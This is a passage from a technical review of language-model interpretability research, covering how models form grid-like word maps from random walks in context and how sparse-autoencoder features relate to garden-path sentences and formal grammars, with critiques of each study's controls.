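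### How mixing can draw a map

If the model doesn't need the grid, why is it there? Arditi suggests that it's a byproduct of the previous-token heads. In a random walk, these heads always copy information from a neighbor. "Bird" comes after "apple", "car" and "milk" about equally often. Averaging the activations over many occurrences of "bird" should therefore give a vector for "bird" plus an average of the vectors for its neighbors:

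$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}e_j$$

Here $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbors of word $i$.

Four words in a line are enough to see what this does. Take the top row of the grid by itself, and let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the starting vectors for "apple", "bird", "car" and "egg", all of length one and perpendicular to each other. The squared distance between any two of them is 2, so the vectors contain no trace of the line. Now add to each word the average of its neighbors:

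- "apple" becomes $a+b$
- "bird" becomes $b+\tfrac12(a+c)$
- "car" becomes $c+\tfrac12(b+d)$
- "egg" becomes $d+c$

The difference between "apple" and "bird" is now $\tfrac12(a-c)$, whose squared length is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=0.5$. The other pairs work the same way:

| Pair | Steps apart | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple–bird, car–egg | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| bird–car | 1 | 2 | 1 |
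| apple–car, bird–egg | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| apple–egg | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The distances now increase with the number of steps. The normalized Dirichlet energy falls from $6/12=0.50$ to $2/11\approx0.18$. By either measure, the vectors appear to have learned the line, although no part of the calculation predicts a next word or uses a map.

Arditi did the same for the full grid, using 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. One round of mixing was enough for PCA to show a clear grid. Individual activations from Llama also fit the explanation. When Arditi plotted them, the activation at a word tended to lie between the average activation for that word and the average for the word before it.

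This process has a limit that the four-word line is too short to show. Mixing gives two words something in common only if they are neighbors or share a neighbor. In a long line, away from the ends, the squared distances after one round are 1 at one step, 2.5 at two steps, and 3 at every greater distance, so words three steps apart are no closer than words 20 steps apart. PCA can still put the whole line in order, because the overlapping neighborhoods determine the order. The activations need to contain only the local connections, which the analysis assembles into a map. Huang and colleagues' cipher key also came from combining many separate readings.

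This suggests testing on longer lines whether the distances between activations level off after two steps. Lepori and colleagues could check this with their 25-word lines, where they found that activation distances correlated with distances on the line. Each additional round of mixing extends the reach by two steps, so a gradual increase along the whole line would require many rounds of mixing or a more global representation.

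Arditi acknowledges that the calculation is much simpler than a real network. A real head transforms the previous word's vector before adding it, and can write to only a limited number of dimensions. The network also has many heads and layers that change the activations further.

A more serious gap, which Arditi also raises, is that mixing so far explains the grid's shape much better than its late appearance. Previous-token heads operate from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Averaging over more words can't be the reason in Park and colleagues' experiment, because they always averaged over the last 50 words once the prompt was longer than that. Something in the model must build up as the prompt grows. One possibility is that heads in later layers gather information from earlier occurrences of the same word, so that the representation of each new "bird"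 includes more information from its neighbors. Arditi points to a theory in which mixing repeats this way across layers and along the context, but did not test it.

### Deleting the layout

Switching off a head removes everything it does. Researchers can test whether the grid itself matters by leaving the heads alone and deleting only the directions in which the grid appears. Park and colleagues report a preliminary experiment of this kind, in which changing the activations along the principal components affected the model's accuracy.

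In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) reproduced the grid and ran a fuller test. Ransome took the top two components from ten different walks on the same grid, found three directions that covered 93.3% of the variation among them, and deleted those three from the model's activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%. Ransome concludes that the layout contributes to the predictions, though the model does not depend on it entirely.

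The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the control is weak. It deletes three random directions out of 4,096, which removes very little of any activation. Ransome's three directions are the ones along which the words differ most, so deleting them probably makes it harder for later layers to tell the words apart. It may also erase some information about the previous word, which the induction heads need to copy. Either effect would reduce accuracy even if the model never used the layout as a map. A better control would delete the top directions from prompts with the same 16 words in random order, where the words are just as distinct but have no regular neighbors.

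Ransome also combined the two kinds of ablation. Switching off 32 of what Ransome calls copy heads left accuracy at 28%, and deleting the three directions as well lowered it to 20%, about the level of guessing. Ransome interprets the further drop as evidence that the heads and the layout each contribute something separate. But Ransome misreports Arditi's result while arguing against it. Ransome writes that switching off induction heads destroyed the grid, whereas Arditi found that the grid survived this and disappeared only when the previous-token heads were switched off. Ransome's accuracies for copy heads are close to Arditi's for previous-token heads, so the copy heads are probably previous-token heads.

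A less prominent finding of Ransome's matters more for methods that extract features. The layout appeared in nearly the same directions from one walk to the next when the words kept their positions, but in barely related directions when the same words moved to new positions. Mixing predicts this, because a word's average depends on its neighbors. An SAE trained beforehand is therefore unlikely to have an entry for something like "top left of the map", since the direction for that position would change with each new map.

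### Signs of more than copying

Other researchers think the model infers something about the graph as a whole. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B walks on a 16-word grid, a 16-word ring, or a mixture of the two in 100-token segments. They conclude that the model both copies and infers structure, but their evidence that it infers structure varies a lot in quality.

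They fitted the accuracy for each graph with a curve in which the model starts out skeptical and changes its mind as evidence accumulates:

$$\hat p(N)=p_0+(q-p_0)\,\sigma\big(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\big),\qquad b=b_0-\lambda\,C(G)$$

$N$ is the length of the context, $p_0$ and $q$ are the accuracies before and after the change, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. $C(G)$ is the number of bits needed to list the graph's connections, which is 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fit gave a positive $\lambda$, meaning that the model needed more evidence for the more complex graph. Copying might also produce this difference, although Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that it would not. The ring has 16 connections and the grid has 24, so in a walk of the same length each connected pair of words recurs more often on the ring. A model that copies, and grows more confident with repetition,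 would also learn the ring faster.

Their PCA results have a similar problem. When they mixed the two graphs evenly, using the same 16 words for both, they found the two layouts in "orthogonal subspaces", and they argue that copying would have blended them. But PCA always makes its components perpendicular, so finding the layouts on different components does not show that the model keeps them apart. The researchers list measuring the angles properly as a next step. They also report that the ring's normalized energy rose from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 in long ones. Lower values mean a better match, so this small change goes against their argument. They normalize energy differently here, so these values aren't comparable with those above.

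In the causal tests, the researchers paired each grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended in the same word, then copied the activation at that word from the grid run into the ring run. Doing this at layer 16 shifted the preference for grid neighbors over ring neighbors by 0.60 of the full difference between the two runs. The shift was 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. A nearly complete shift at layer 30 is expected in a 32-layer model, since by then the activation largely determines the output.

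Kowalyshyn and colleagues also looked at connections that never occurred in the ring prompt, and the swap made the model favor these too in late layers. They take this as evidence against simple copying. But the inserted activation came from the grid prompt, where a walk of 1,400 words would have crossed each connection almost 60 times. The model could have copied the neighbors there, and the swap would then have transferred the result.

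Their best evidence comes from steering. They averaged the difference between final activations in grid and ring prompts, then added five times this difference to the activations in new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way toward the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it 2%, and a vector computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. So the model seems to have a direction that distinguishes one kind of graph from the other. Han and colleagues found something similar for binary operations, where the activations could be used to identify which of several operations the prompt demonstrated. But the direction does not contain the key, and the connections missing from the prompt remained hard to shift by steering.

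*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) describes a better way to rule out simple copying. The walk again takes place on a 4-by-4 grid, but the model never sees the positions directly. Each position has four words of its own, and each visit adds one of them, chosen at random, to the prompt. Suppose "rain" belongs to one position and "lamp" to the position next to it. The researchers kept some transitions, such as "rain lamp", out of the prompt and tested whether the model expected them. It did, even though there was no earlier "rain lamp" to copy.

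To expect "lamp" after "rain", the model must treat "rain" somewhat like "desk". It could do this by inferring the grid, but a smaller step would be enough. "Rain" and "desk" have the same neighbors, so mixing would make their activations similar. An induction head that matches earlier occurrences of "rain" might then partly match "desk" too, and copy the "lamp" that followed it. The geometry produced by mixing would then be useful after all, because it would help the model recognize words that play the same role. The paper does report that the geometry changes, with activations following straighter paths as the model learns the grid, but this is a correlation. Repeating Arditi's ablations on this task would show whether the same heads are responsible.

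### Tasks that need the map

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use the map for anything besides continuing the walk. They call a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if it does not. The same representation may be deployable when the model continues the walk and inert when it is given a different task.

They used Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion, all trained to follow instructions. The maps were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words, with many random assignments of words to positions. For the lines, they gave the model randomly chosen pairs of neighbors instead of a walk. The layouts formed much as they had in Llama, though less steadily for some combinations of model and map.

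The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In the prefilled condition, the researchers put the walk at the start of the model's reply, and the model had to continue it. In the instruction condition, they put the walk in the user's message and asked the model to reply with the next word, so several formatting tokens came between the last word of the walk and the answer.

Across 1,000 word assignments for each combination, the models reliably gave a valid next word in the prefilled condition but struggled to do so in the instruction condition. The layouts were about equally good in both conditions, if anything slightly better in the instruction condition. Longer walks did not help. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models had the representation but could not use it after a delay.

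Copying can also explain this result. In the prefilled condition, the current token is the last word of the walk, so an induction head can match it directly. In the instruction condition, the current token is a formatting marker, so the head has to use a word from further back, as with the equals signs in the dax prompt. If the models had been using the map to predict the next word, a few extra tokens should have mattered less. The result is therefore further evidence that the models succeed at continuing a walk by copying, though the researchers did not test this by switching off heads.

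In their second experiment, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule that moves from one position to another. In the grid above, "two steps down" would give "apple → box", "bird → sand" and "car → sun", and the model would have to complete "egg →" with "mango". "Egg" and "mango" are never next to each other in the walk, so the model can't copy the answer. The researchers also tried one step down, and a move of two steps down and one across on the 25-word grid. Most prompts had ten examples, but those for the two-step rule on the small grid had six, because only eight pairs fit the rule.

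Lepori and colleagues calculated that naming any neighbor of the word would score about 53% on the one-step rule for lines, where most words have two neighbors, and 31% to 33% for grids. All the open models struggled. Their better results included about 40% correct on the 4-by-4 grid, for both the one-step and the two-step rule.

For one step, 40% is barely above the 33% a model would get by naming a random neighbor. For two steps, neighbors are always wrong, but a model could still get 33% by picking at random from the words not yet used. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses a thirteenth, so the answer is always one of the remaining three. The researchers don't discuss this baseline. It isn't clear that the models used this shortcut, but 40% is not good evidence that they used the map.

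Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models had too few examples to work out the rule. They described the grid explicitly in the prompt, with the coordinates of each word, and gave the same kind of examples. Accuracy was typically much higher, and some models got more than 75% right on the 4-by-4 grid, so the main difficulty was getting the positions from the walk. To test whether the models had failed to connect the examples with the walk, the researchers added complete demonstrations of the task to the prompt, each with its own walk and examples, but accuracy remained poor.

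The activations fit this account. When the map's words appeared in the examples of the rule, their layout matched the map less well than it had during the walk, so the models did not carry the map over to where they needed it. Mixing could be a simple explanation. In the examples, the word before "sand" (ignoring the arrow) is "bird", which is two steps away on the map, so previous-token heads no longer add neighbors.

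Calling the map "inert" may therefore wrongly imply that these models have one. They may store a map that they can't use. Or their activations may contain only information about which word came just before, which the researcher's averaging and PCA turn into a map. The models do use that local information, because induction heads need it for copying, but they fail to use the overall layout, which they may never have assembled. A model would fail the rule task in either case, so the task can't distinguish between these possibilities. One could train a probe on many different maps to predict, from the activations at two words, how many steps apart they are. If it could distinguish five steps from eight on maps it had not seen, the activations would contain more information than one or two rounds of mixing can provide.

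Lepori and colleagues also gave the rule task to four models that write out their reasoning before they answer: GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google. Some did fairly well on lines with the one-step and two-step rules, and better than the open models, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Most could still predict the next word of a walk reasonably well, especially on grids.

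Both Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they too could apply the rule. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. The grading was lenient because it did not check where they placed the words. Their scores improved when they were told the size of the grid and that the rule moves between positions, but did not reach 100%.

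It is unclear how much the written reasoning helped. Limiting it to 128 tokens usually made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but removing it from Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made that model much better, especially at predicting the next word on lines. The researchers could not examine any of these models' activations, so the experiments don't show whether a layout had formed in them.

All four models date from 2025, and both companies have since released stronger ones. Newer models may well do better, since a model that can write at length could in principle list each word's neighbors and draw the grid in its reasoning, without any internal map. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, from October 2026, tests models of three sizes on the word grid again, but it scores only the probability of valid next words. A model could score well on that measure by copying, so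 the rule task or something like it would be needed to show whether newer models can use a map learned from a walk.

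## Garden-path sentences and formal grammars seen through sparse autoencoders

A model can learn the layout of an invented word map only from its prompt, but it learns grammatical structure in training. Researchers can check SAE features for grammar against a right answer, because linguists can say how the words of an English sentence fit together and the rules of an artificial grammar are known exactly. The two main studies seem to disagree. In one, changing a few syntactic features reverses the reading a model favors, while in the other, changing features that match the grammar almost perfectly has no effect. Much of this disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their features.

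### One sentence with two readings

In a garden-path sentence, the opening suggests a grammatical reading that later words rule out. An example is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". After the first six words, there are two ways to parse it:

- "The deer" is the object of "hunted", and the main clause has not started yet.
- "Hunted" has no object, and "the deer" is the subject of the main clause.

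Most people adopt the first reading. Then they reach "ran", which needs a subject, and only "the deer" can be that subject. A comma after "hunted" would have prevented the misreading.

People slow down at words like "ran", and psycholinguists use these delays to test theories of reading. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2025) summarizes two disputes. The first is whether readers consider one parse at a time or several at once. The second is whether readers respond to a failed parse by repairing the structure they have already built or by analyzing the words again from scratch.

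The same questions apply to language models that process text from left to right, since they also receive "the deer" before "ran". Researchers can look for both readings in a model's activations instead of inferring them from delays.

### Scoring features by the word that comes next

Hanna and Mueller studied Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and repeated most of the work on Gemma 2 2B. They adapted 72 sentence openings from an earlier dataset, 24 of each type. Changing the verb gave them versions that allow only one reading:

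| Type | Ambiguous opening | Verb that forces the garden-path reading | Verb that forces the other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | After the politician **signed** the bill | rejected | arrived |
| Embedded clause | The guitarist **knew** the song | wrote | said |
| Reduced relative clause | The woman **brought** the mail | moved | shown |

Hanna and Mueller judged a model's reading by its next-word probabilities. If "signed the bill" is a complete clause, a comma can follow. If "the bill" is the subject of a new clause, "was" can follow. For the other two sentence types, they used a period instead of the comma. With unambiguous verbs, both models' probabilities shifted in the expected direction. On ambiguous openings, the models favored the garden-path reading for missing objects but the other reading for embedded clauses. People also find embedded clauses easier. Hanna and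 Mueller dropped the reduced relatives from the main feature analysis because Pythia gave both test words low probabilities.

To find the features behind these preferences, they estimated what would happen if they set each SAE feature to zero. Let $m$ be the model's preference for one continuation over the other, and $a$ the feature's activation. A cheap estimate of the effect is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

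This is the slope of the preference multiplied by the distance to zero. If a feature has an activation of 3 and each unit adds 0.1 to the preference, switching it off should lower the preference by about 0.3. A slope measured at a single point can be misleading, so they averaged it over several points between zero and $a$. The sign of the result shows which reading the feature supports.

Each of Hanna and Mueller's Pythia SAEs had 32,768 features. They kept only those with an effect above 0.1 in either direction, which left 65 for missing objects and 155 for embedded clauses. They labeled these by hand because language models labeled syntactic features poorly. One feature is active where a subordinate clause could end, another on the subjects of embedded clauses, and a third on object nouns and nouns after prepositions.

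These sets are far from a full account of the model's behavior. The standard check is to remove every other feature and see how much of the preference survives:

$$F=\text{average of }\frac{m(\text{selected features})-m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{none})}$$

A set of features that fully accounted for the model's preference would score about 1. The Pythia set for embedded clauses scored 0.20. The set for missing objects scored 3.48, meaning its preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's, probably because it omits many features that work against that preference. The two Gemma sets, with about 180 features each, scored 0.07 and 0.23. Hanna and Mueller found that getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features for Pythia and thousands for Gemma, too many to label by hand.

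### Syntactic features and shortcuts

The later layers contained many features that fit one reading or the other, such as detectors for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. But most of the selected features were in the embeddings or the first two layers, and each of these was active on only one word, such as "the". Hanna and Mueller regard such features as a sign that the model uses irrelevant shortcuts, since the presence of "the" should not favor either reading.

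That conclusion goes a little too far. The score measures a feature's total effect, including effects that pass through later features. A model could hardly represent the bill as an object without the information that it has just read "the bill". A word detector can therefore affect the answer because the syntactic features depend on it. Hanna and Mueller reason similarly when they calculate $F$, keeping all the features in the earliest layers because the model needs them to identify the words. To show that "the" acts as a shortcut, one would have to hold the later syntactic features fixed and find that the detector still changes the preference. Some other features had no clear interpretation and influenced the output in inconsistent directions.

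Besides estimating scores for the syntactic features, Hanna and Mueller changed the features' activations directly. In the missing-object sentences, they set Pythia's subject detectors to 2.0 and its object detectors to zero at the final noun. They also made the end-of-clause detectors active at the verb and inactive at the noun. In the bill example, the later layers then receive activations indicating that the clause ended at "signed" and that "the bill" is a subject. The model's preference reversed. It also reversed for embedded clauses, where they made roughly the opposite changes. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

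The result held on a benchmark of 7,952 missing-object and 7,948 embedded-clause sentences, although the researchers had found the features using only 24 sentences of each type. This is good evidence that Pythia uses these groups of features to predict the next word. However, randomly chosen features are a weak control because most features have no influence on these sentences. Word detectors with equally high scores would have been a stronger one.

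The Gemma result for embedded clauses is less convincing. Hanna and Mueller set features to 100, which is not necessarily unusual for these SAEs. The probability of a period rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, and the probability of "was" fell to about one in a billion. This made a period more likely than "was", but together they account for less than half a percent of the probability. The researchers acknowledge that some other continuation probably gained more than either. An intervention that disrupts the model in general could produce the same numbers, so it would help to know which words became more likely.

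### Whether both readings are present

Ambiguous openings activated features for both readings in Pythia. The features' average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, and on average more than half of the features for each reading were active. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model represents both readings.

The method guaranteed part of this result. A feature with zero activation gets a score of zero, so every selected feature must have been active in at least some of these sentences. Averages could also hide a model that commits to one reading in some sentences and to the other in the rest. But if no sentence had activated features for both readings, the two shares could not both average above 50%. At least some openings must therefore activate features for both, though the averages don't show how many do, or whether both are active at the same word.

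Hanna and Mueller also trained a probe, on sentences that linguists had parsed by hand, to predict the grammatical relation between two words from their activations. For the verb and the final noun, the probe mostly predicted a verb-object relation in the missing-object sentences and no relation in the embedded-clause sentences. It gave some probability to both readings in every layer.

This doesn't show that the model is keeping two readings open, because the same probe usually gave some probability to the reading that the grammar excludes even when the researchers ran it on the unambiguous versions. It also did poorly at choosing the correct reading for missing-object sentences with verbs like "arrived", which read oddly without a comma. A clear rise in the probability of the less likely reading when the sentence became ambiguous would be stronger evidence.

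The probe is more useful as a check on the features. Hanna and Mueller ranked SAE features by their effect on the probe's output and compared the top ones with the features that affect the model's next-word prediction. In layers 3 and 4, which contain many of the interpretable syntactic features, about 35 to 45% of the next-word features were also among the top probe features, compared with almost none expected by chance. Many of the features that influence the model's predictions therefore also carry information about the relation between the two words.

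Even if the model represents both readings, it may not have detected the ambiguity. It was trained to spread probability over possible next words, and a comma and "was" are both possible. Features that support each word could be active together without any component detecting that the two readings are incompatible. Hanna and Mueller make this distinction and leave open whether models recognize ambiguity.

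### Follow-up questions

The researchers then gave the models complete garden-path sentences and asked about them. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for instance, the correct answer to "Did the boy smile?" is yes, but the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because someone fed the chicken to the boy. Pythia gave the same answer to every question, while Gemma got 83.3% right on embedded clauses and 70.9% on missing objects, so the analysis uses only Gemma.

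If Gemma answered the questions from its earlier parse, the features that mattered for predicting the next word should matter again. Of the features that mattered for either the next word or the questions, only 0% mattered for both with embedded clauses and 0.2% with missing objects. The most influential features for the questions mostly promoted "Yes" or "No" regardless of grammar, and some were active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repairs its earlier parse nor builds a new one, at least not with features that have much influence on the answer.

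The lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it appears from those percentages. The model needs different output features to choose between a comma and "was" than to choose between "Yes" and "No", regardless of its earlier processing. The Gemma feature sets also accounted for less than a quarter of the next-word preference, so shared features could easily lie below the cutoff.

Ablation is a more direct test. Removing the ten strongest features on either side usually changed accuracy by a few points at most. Oddly, the exception involved features found with *reduced-relative* sentences but tested on missing-object questions. Removing those that supported the garden-path reading raised accuracy from 70.9% to 79.2%, and removing those that opposed it lowered accuracy to 60.4%. Both changes are in the direction one would expect if the model used a parse, but with 24 sentences and two questions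 each, they amount to four and five answers. A larger set of questions is needed to tell whether these features matter or the changes are noise.

So far, the syntactic features resemble the inert word maps. They affect the next word, but there is little evidence that the model uses them for another task about the same sentence.

### What comprehension tests measure

Follow-up questions are also an imperfect test of parsing, even for people. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) showed native English speakers one sentence each, a word at a time, and asked one question about it. People correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of questions about the tempting misreading, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?"

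The researchers varied the sentences to find out why. They reversed the clauses to remove the garden path ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), made the object implausible ("hunted the child"), or used a verb that is complete without an object ("While the boy washed the dog barked loudly"). These are the shares of correct answers:

| Sentence | People, garden path | People, clauses reversed | Gemma 2 9B, garden path | Gemma 2 9B, clauses reversed |
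|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible object | 13% | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| Implausible object | 48% | 56% | 36% | 55% |
| Verb complete without an object | 30% | 64% | 20% | 46% |

In the first row, where the clauses are reversed, nothing in the grammar suggests that the man hunted the deer, yet 80% of people still said he did. They were probably guessing from what usually happens when a man hunts near a deer. That guess isn't unreasonable. Amouyal and colleagues count "yes" as wrong, but they note that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". The sentence makes "no" the correct answer only for verbs like "washed", and the garden path made a large difference for those verbs. Hanna and Mueller's missing-object sentences contain verbs such as "signed", so a question about whether the politician signed the bill would be flawed because its accurate answer would also be "not necessarily".

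A paraphrasing task avoids most of this problem. Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models got more than 90% right when the clauses were reversed, and did worse on garden-path sentences of every type. So models do misparse these sentences, and plausibility can't explain all of their errors. Across the models they tested, the probability of a correct answer to the question also helped predict whether the paraphrase would be correct.

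OpenAI's o1-preview did best on the questions, averaging 78%. It was a strong model at the time, but much stronger ones have come out since, so we can infer little from its score about current systems. The models' errors are still interesting because the models could see the whole sentence, while people saw each word for less than half a second. Within each model family, larger models were more like people in which items they found hard.

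Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, measured how unexpected the decisive word is using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. For each of 100 garden-path sentences, they subtracted the surprisal of the same word in a closely matched sentence without a garden path. In the left-to-right models GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, the excess averaged 6.18 for missing-object sentences and was much smaller for the other types. In models of the BERT family, which see the words on both sides, it averaged 2.51 for missing-object sentences. Baitalik and Datta caution that the two kinds of model need different scoring methods, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

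The two behavioral studies are compatible, since a high surprisal at "ran" can come before either a successful revision or a lasting mistake. The models in the 2026 study are older and far smaller than most of those Amouyal and colleagues tested. Together, the studies lend modest support to the difference between sentence types in the SAE results. Missing-object sentences, the type for which Pythia and Gemma favored the garden path, disrupted GPT-2 most, and Gemma answered fewer questions correctly about them than about embedded-clause sentences. Baitalik and Datta had planned to include two larger Pythia models, but excluded them after checks found suspicious repeated values in the scores.

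### Grammars with known rules

English is an awkward test for sparse autoencoders because nobody has a complete list of the structural facts a model should represent. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used artificial grammars for which they could write such a list. Researchers had run such tests on autoencoders for images, but the group saw a lack of similar results for text.

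They trained a small transformer with two layers on each of three grammars:

- **Brackets.** Every string consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. The natural quantity to track is depth, the number of brackets still open.
- **Arithmetic.** Expressions put the operator first, so √9 + 4 becomes "+ √ 9 4". Operators take one, two or three arguments.
- **Simple English.** Sentences contain subjects, verbs and objects, with ten words for each of six parts of speech. An adjective must come directly before a noun.

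In the arithmetic grammar, a counter is enough to tell when an expression is complete. It starts at 1, and a symbol that takes $n$ arguments changes it by $n-1$:

$$c_t=c_{t-1}+n_t-1$$

A digit takes no arguments, so it lowers the count by one. For "+ √ 9 4", the count goes like this:

| Symbol read | Start | + | √ | 9 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions still needed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

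All three models learned their grammars well, and more than 99% of the strings they generated were valid. Menon and colleagues then trained SAEs on the activations after the first layer. They inspected the features by hand, proposed an explanation for each, and calculated how closely the feature's activation followed the explanation:

| Grammar | Explanation of the feature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
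| Arithmetic | Exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 |
| Arithmetic | Last symbol | 0.984 |
| English | Adverb | 0.999 |
| English | Adjective | 0.985 |
| English | Verb | 0.964 |
| English | Conjunction | 0.932 |
| Brackets | No open brackets of the first type | 0.925 |
| Brackets | No open brackets of the second type | 0.814 |
| Brackets | Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |

These matches are impressive for a method that used no labels. But most of them come from SAEs that could use up to 128 features at a time to describe an activation of only 128 numbers. These SAEs were hardly sparse, so the results may not carry over to the much sparser SAEs that researchers use on large models.

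### How much depends on the training choices

The features appeared only with some ways of training the SAE. An alternative to the usual penalty on total activation, called top-$k$, keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. Menon and colleagues also varied the SAE's size and the way they rescaled its inputs and outputs. To measure quality, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and counted how many of the generated strings were still valid. Each cell gives that percentage, with the penalty first and top-$k$ second:

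| Rescaling | Brackets | Arithmetic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 / 49.3 | 33.3 / 99.9 | 0.3 / 92.5 |
| Input only | 0.0 / 50.0 | 0.1 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 80.8 |
| Input and decoder, with a learned offset | 0.0 / 3.5 | 6.5 / 69.1 | 1.1 / 50.1 |
| Input and reconstruction | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |

Top-$k$ did far better almost everywhere, but it also failed when the researchers rescaled both the input and the reconstruction. Each number is an average over several SAE sizes and several penalty strengths or values of $k$, so the best SAE in a cell may be much better than the average. Menon and colleagues write that SAEs with the penalty consistently failed to yield interpretable features, but they list an exception, the feature for the last symbol of an arithmetic expression.

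Someone who tried only one recipe could have concluded that the model doesn't represent parts of speech. This is a reason to trust a failed search for a feature less than a successful one.

### Features that match but do nothing

Menon and colleagues next tested whether the models use these features. They gave the arithmetic model unfinished expressions and held the "one more needed" feature at its maximum, zero, or the negative of its maximum. If the model used the feature, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression. In the examples they list, the expressions needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts, and the model supplied exactly that many in every condition.

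In the English model, the researchers held the adjective feature at 11 different values while the model wrote sentences. Since only a noun can follow an adjective, a high value should have produced more nouns, but the mix of parts of speech hardly changed and the sentences stayed grammatical. Features for other parts of speech had no visible effect either.

Menon and colleagues explain this by analogy with research on images, where training an autoencoder only to rebuild its input often fails to separate the factors that generated the data. The SAE's training rewards accurate reconstruction and ignores what the later layers do with the result. That makes unused features possible, but it doesn't show why these particular ones had no effect, and the experiments don't isolate the cause. There are at least three candidates:

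- **Other features carry the same information.** Suppressing the adjective feature at "red" leaves the features for the word "red" intact. With only ten adjectives to learn, the second layer could go by the individual words.
- **The second layer does its own counting.** It can attend to all the earlier symbols, so it might not need the count that the SAE found after the first layer.
- **The feature is only a piece of the quantity.** "Exactly one more" is one value of a counter that can also be 4 or 8. The model may read the counter from a direction that the SAE has split up.

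Activation patching would help to choose between these explanations. The test would use two unfinished expressions, one needing four more parts and the other two, and copy the whole activation at the last symbol from the first into the second. If the model then writes four parts, the activation contains the count and the model uses it, so the SAE has divided it up badly. If the model still writes two, it probably gets the count from elsewhere.

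The results may differ from those of the garden-path study because the two studies selected features differently. Hanna and Mueller started with features that affected the output and then checked whether they were syntactic, while Menon and colleagues started with features that matched the grammar and then checked whether they affected the output. Both results can hold in the same model if many features match the grammar but only some of them influence the next word. Hanna and Mueller also changed whole groups of features at specific words, which leaves fewer duplicates to carry the old information. A simple test of whether selection explains the difference would be to apply each selection method to the other study's models.

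Menon and colleagues support their result by citing work from the same year by Chaudhary and Geiger, who found something similar for factual knowledge in GPT-2 small. They also acknowledge studies in which SAE features did have clear effects, such as one where a feature for Arabic text made a model write more Arabic. So there is a real risk that features chosen by correlation will have no effect, but we can't assume this of every SAE feature.

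### Training for an effect on the output

Menon and colleagues then tried to build the effect into the SAE's training. They added a third term to the reconstruction error and the sparsity term. For two tokens with SAE features $z_1$ and $z_2$, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{causal}}=\Big\lVert\, g\big(\lambda z_1+(1-\lambda)z_2\big)-\big[\lambda\,g(z_1)+(1-\lambda)\,g(z_2)\big]\Big\rVert^2$$

up to a constant factor. Here $g$ is everything that follows the SAE's encoder, from the features to the model's output scores, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Moving partway from one token's features to the other's should move the output the same part of the way. The second token is the one in the same sequence whose features are most similar, which keeps the changes small.

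This worked for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Raising the adjective feature now produced more nouns, and raising the verb feature produced fewer verbs. The sentences quickly became ungrammatical as the effect grew. Menon and colleagues see this as evidence that the features remain entangled with others, but their test would produce some ungrammatical sentences even if they weren't. They held the feature at a fixed value for every word, and a model that treats every word as an adjective should write strings of nouns. Changing the feature at a single word would be a fairer test.

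However, the new term yielded no interpretable features for the bracket and arithmetic grammars, or for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions in English. This is because it rewards features whose effect on the output is close to linear. Attention is strongly nonlinear and an MLP is less so, which pushes the SAE toward features that act through the MLP. The MLP can handle adjectives, verbs and adverbs alone because what follows them depends only on the part of speech, but what follows a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, and the model needs attention to determine that.

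A further measurement supports this explanation. Menon and colleagues raised an adjective feature and let the change reach only one part of the second layer at a time. Passing it through the MLP alone reproduced almost the whole effect, while passing it through attention alone barely changed the output. The causal training therefore lost the features that matter most for recovering structure, which are those that depend on context, including the arithmetic counter and bracket depth.

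### From syntactic features to a parse

A parse shows which words belong together. A feature for object nouns doesn't provide this information, even when it is accurate and the model uses it. In "The man who fed the dog hunted the deer", the feature should be active at both "dog" and "deer", but it would not show which noun goes with which verb. The model also needs some way to link each noun to its verb, perhaps with tags like those that link names to countries in the binding experiments.

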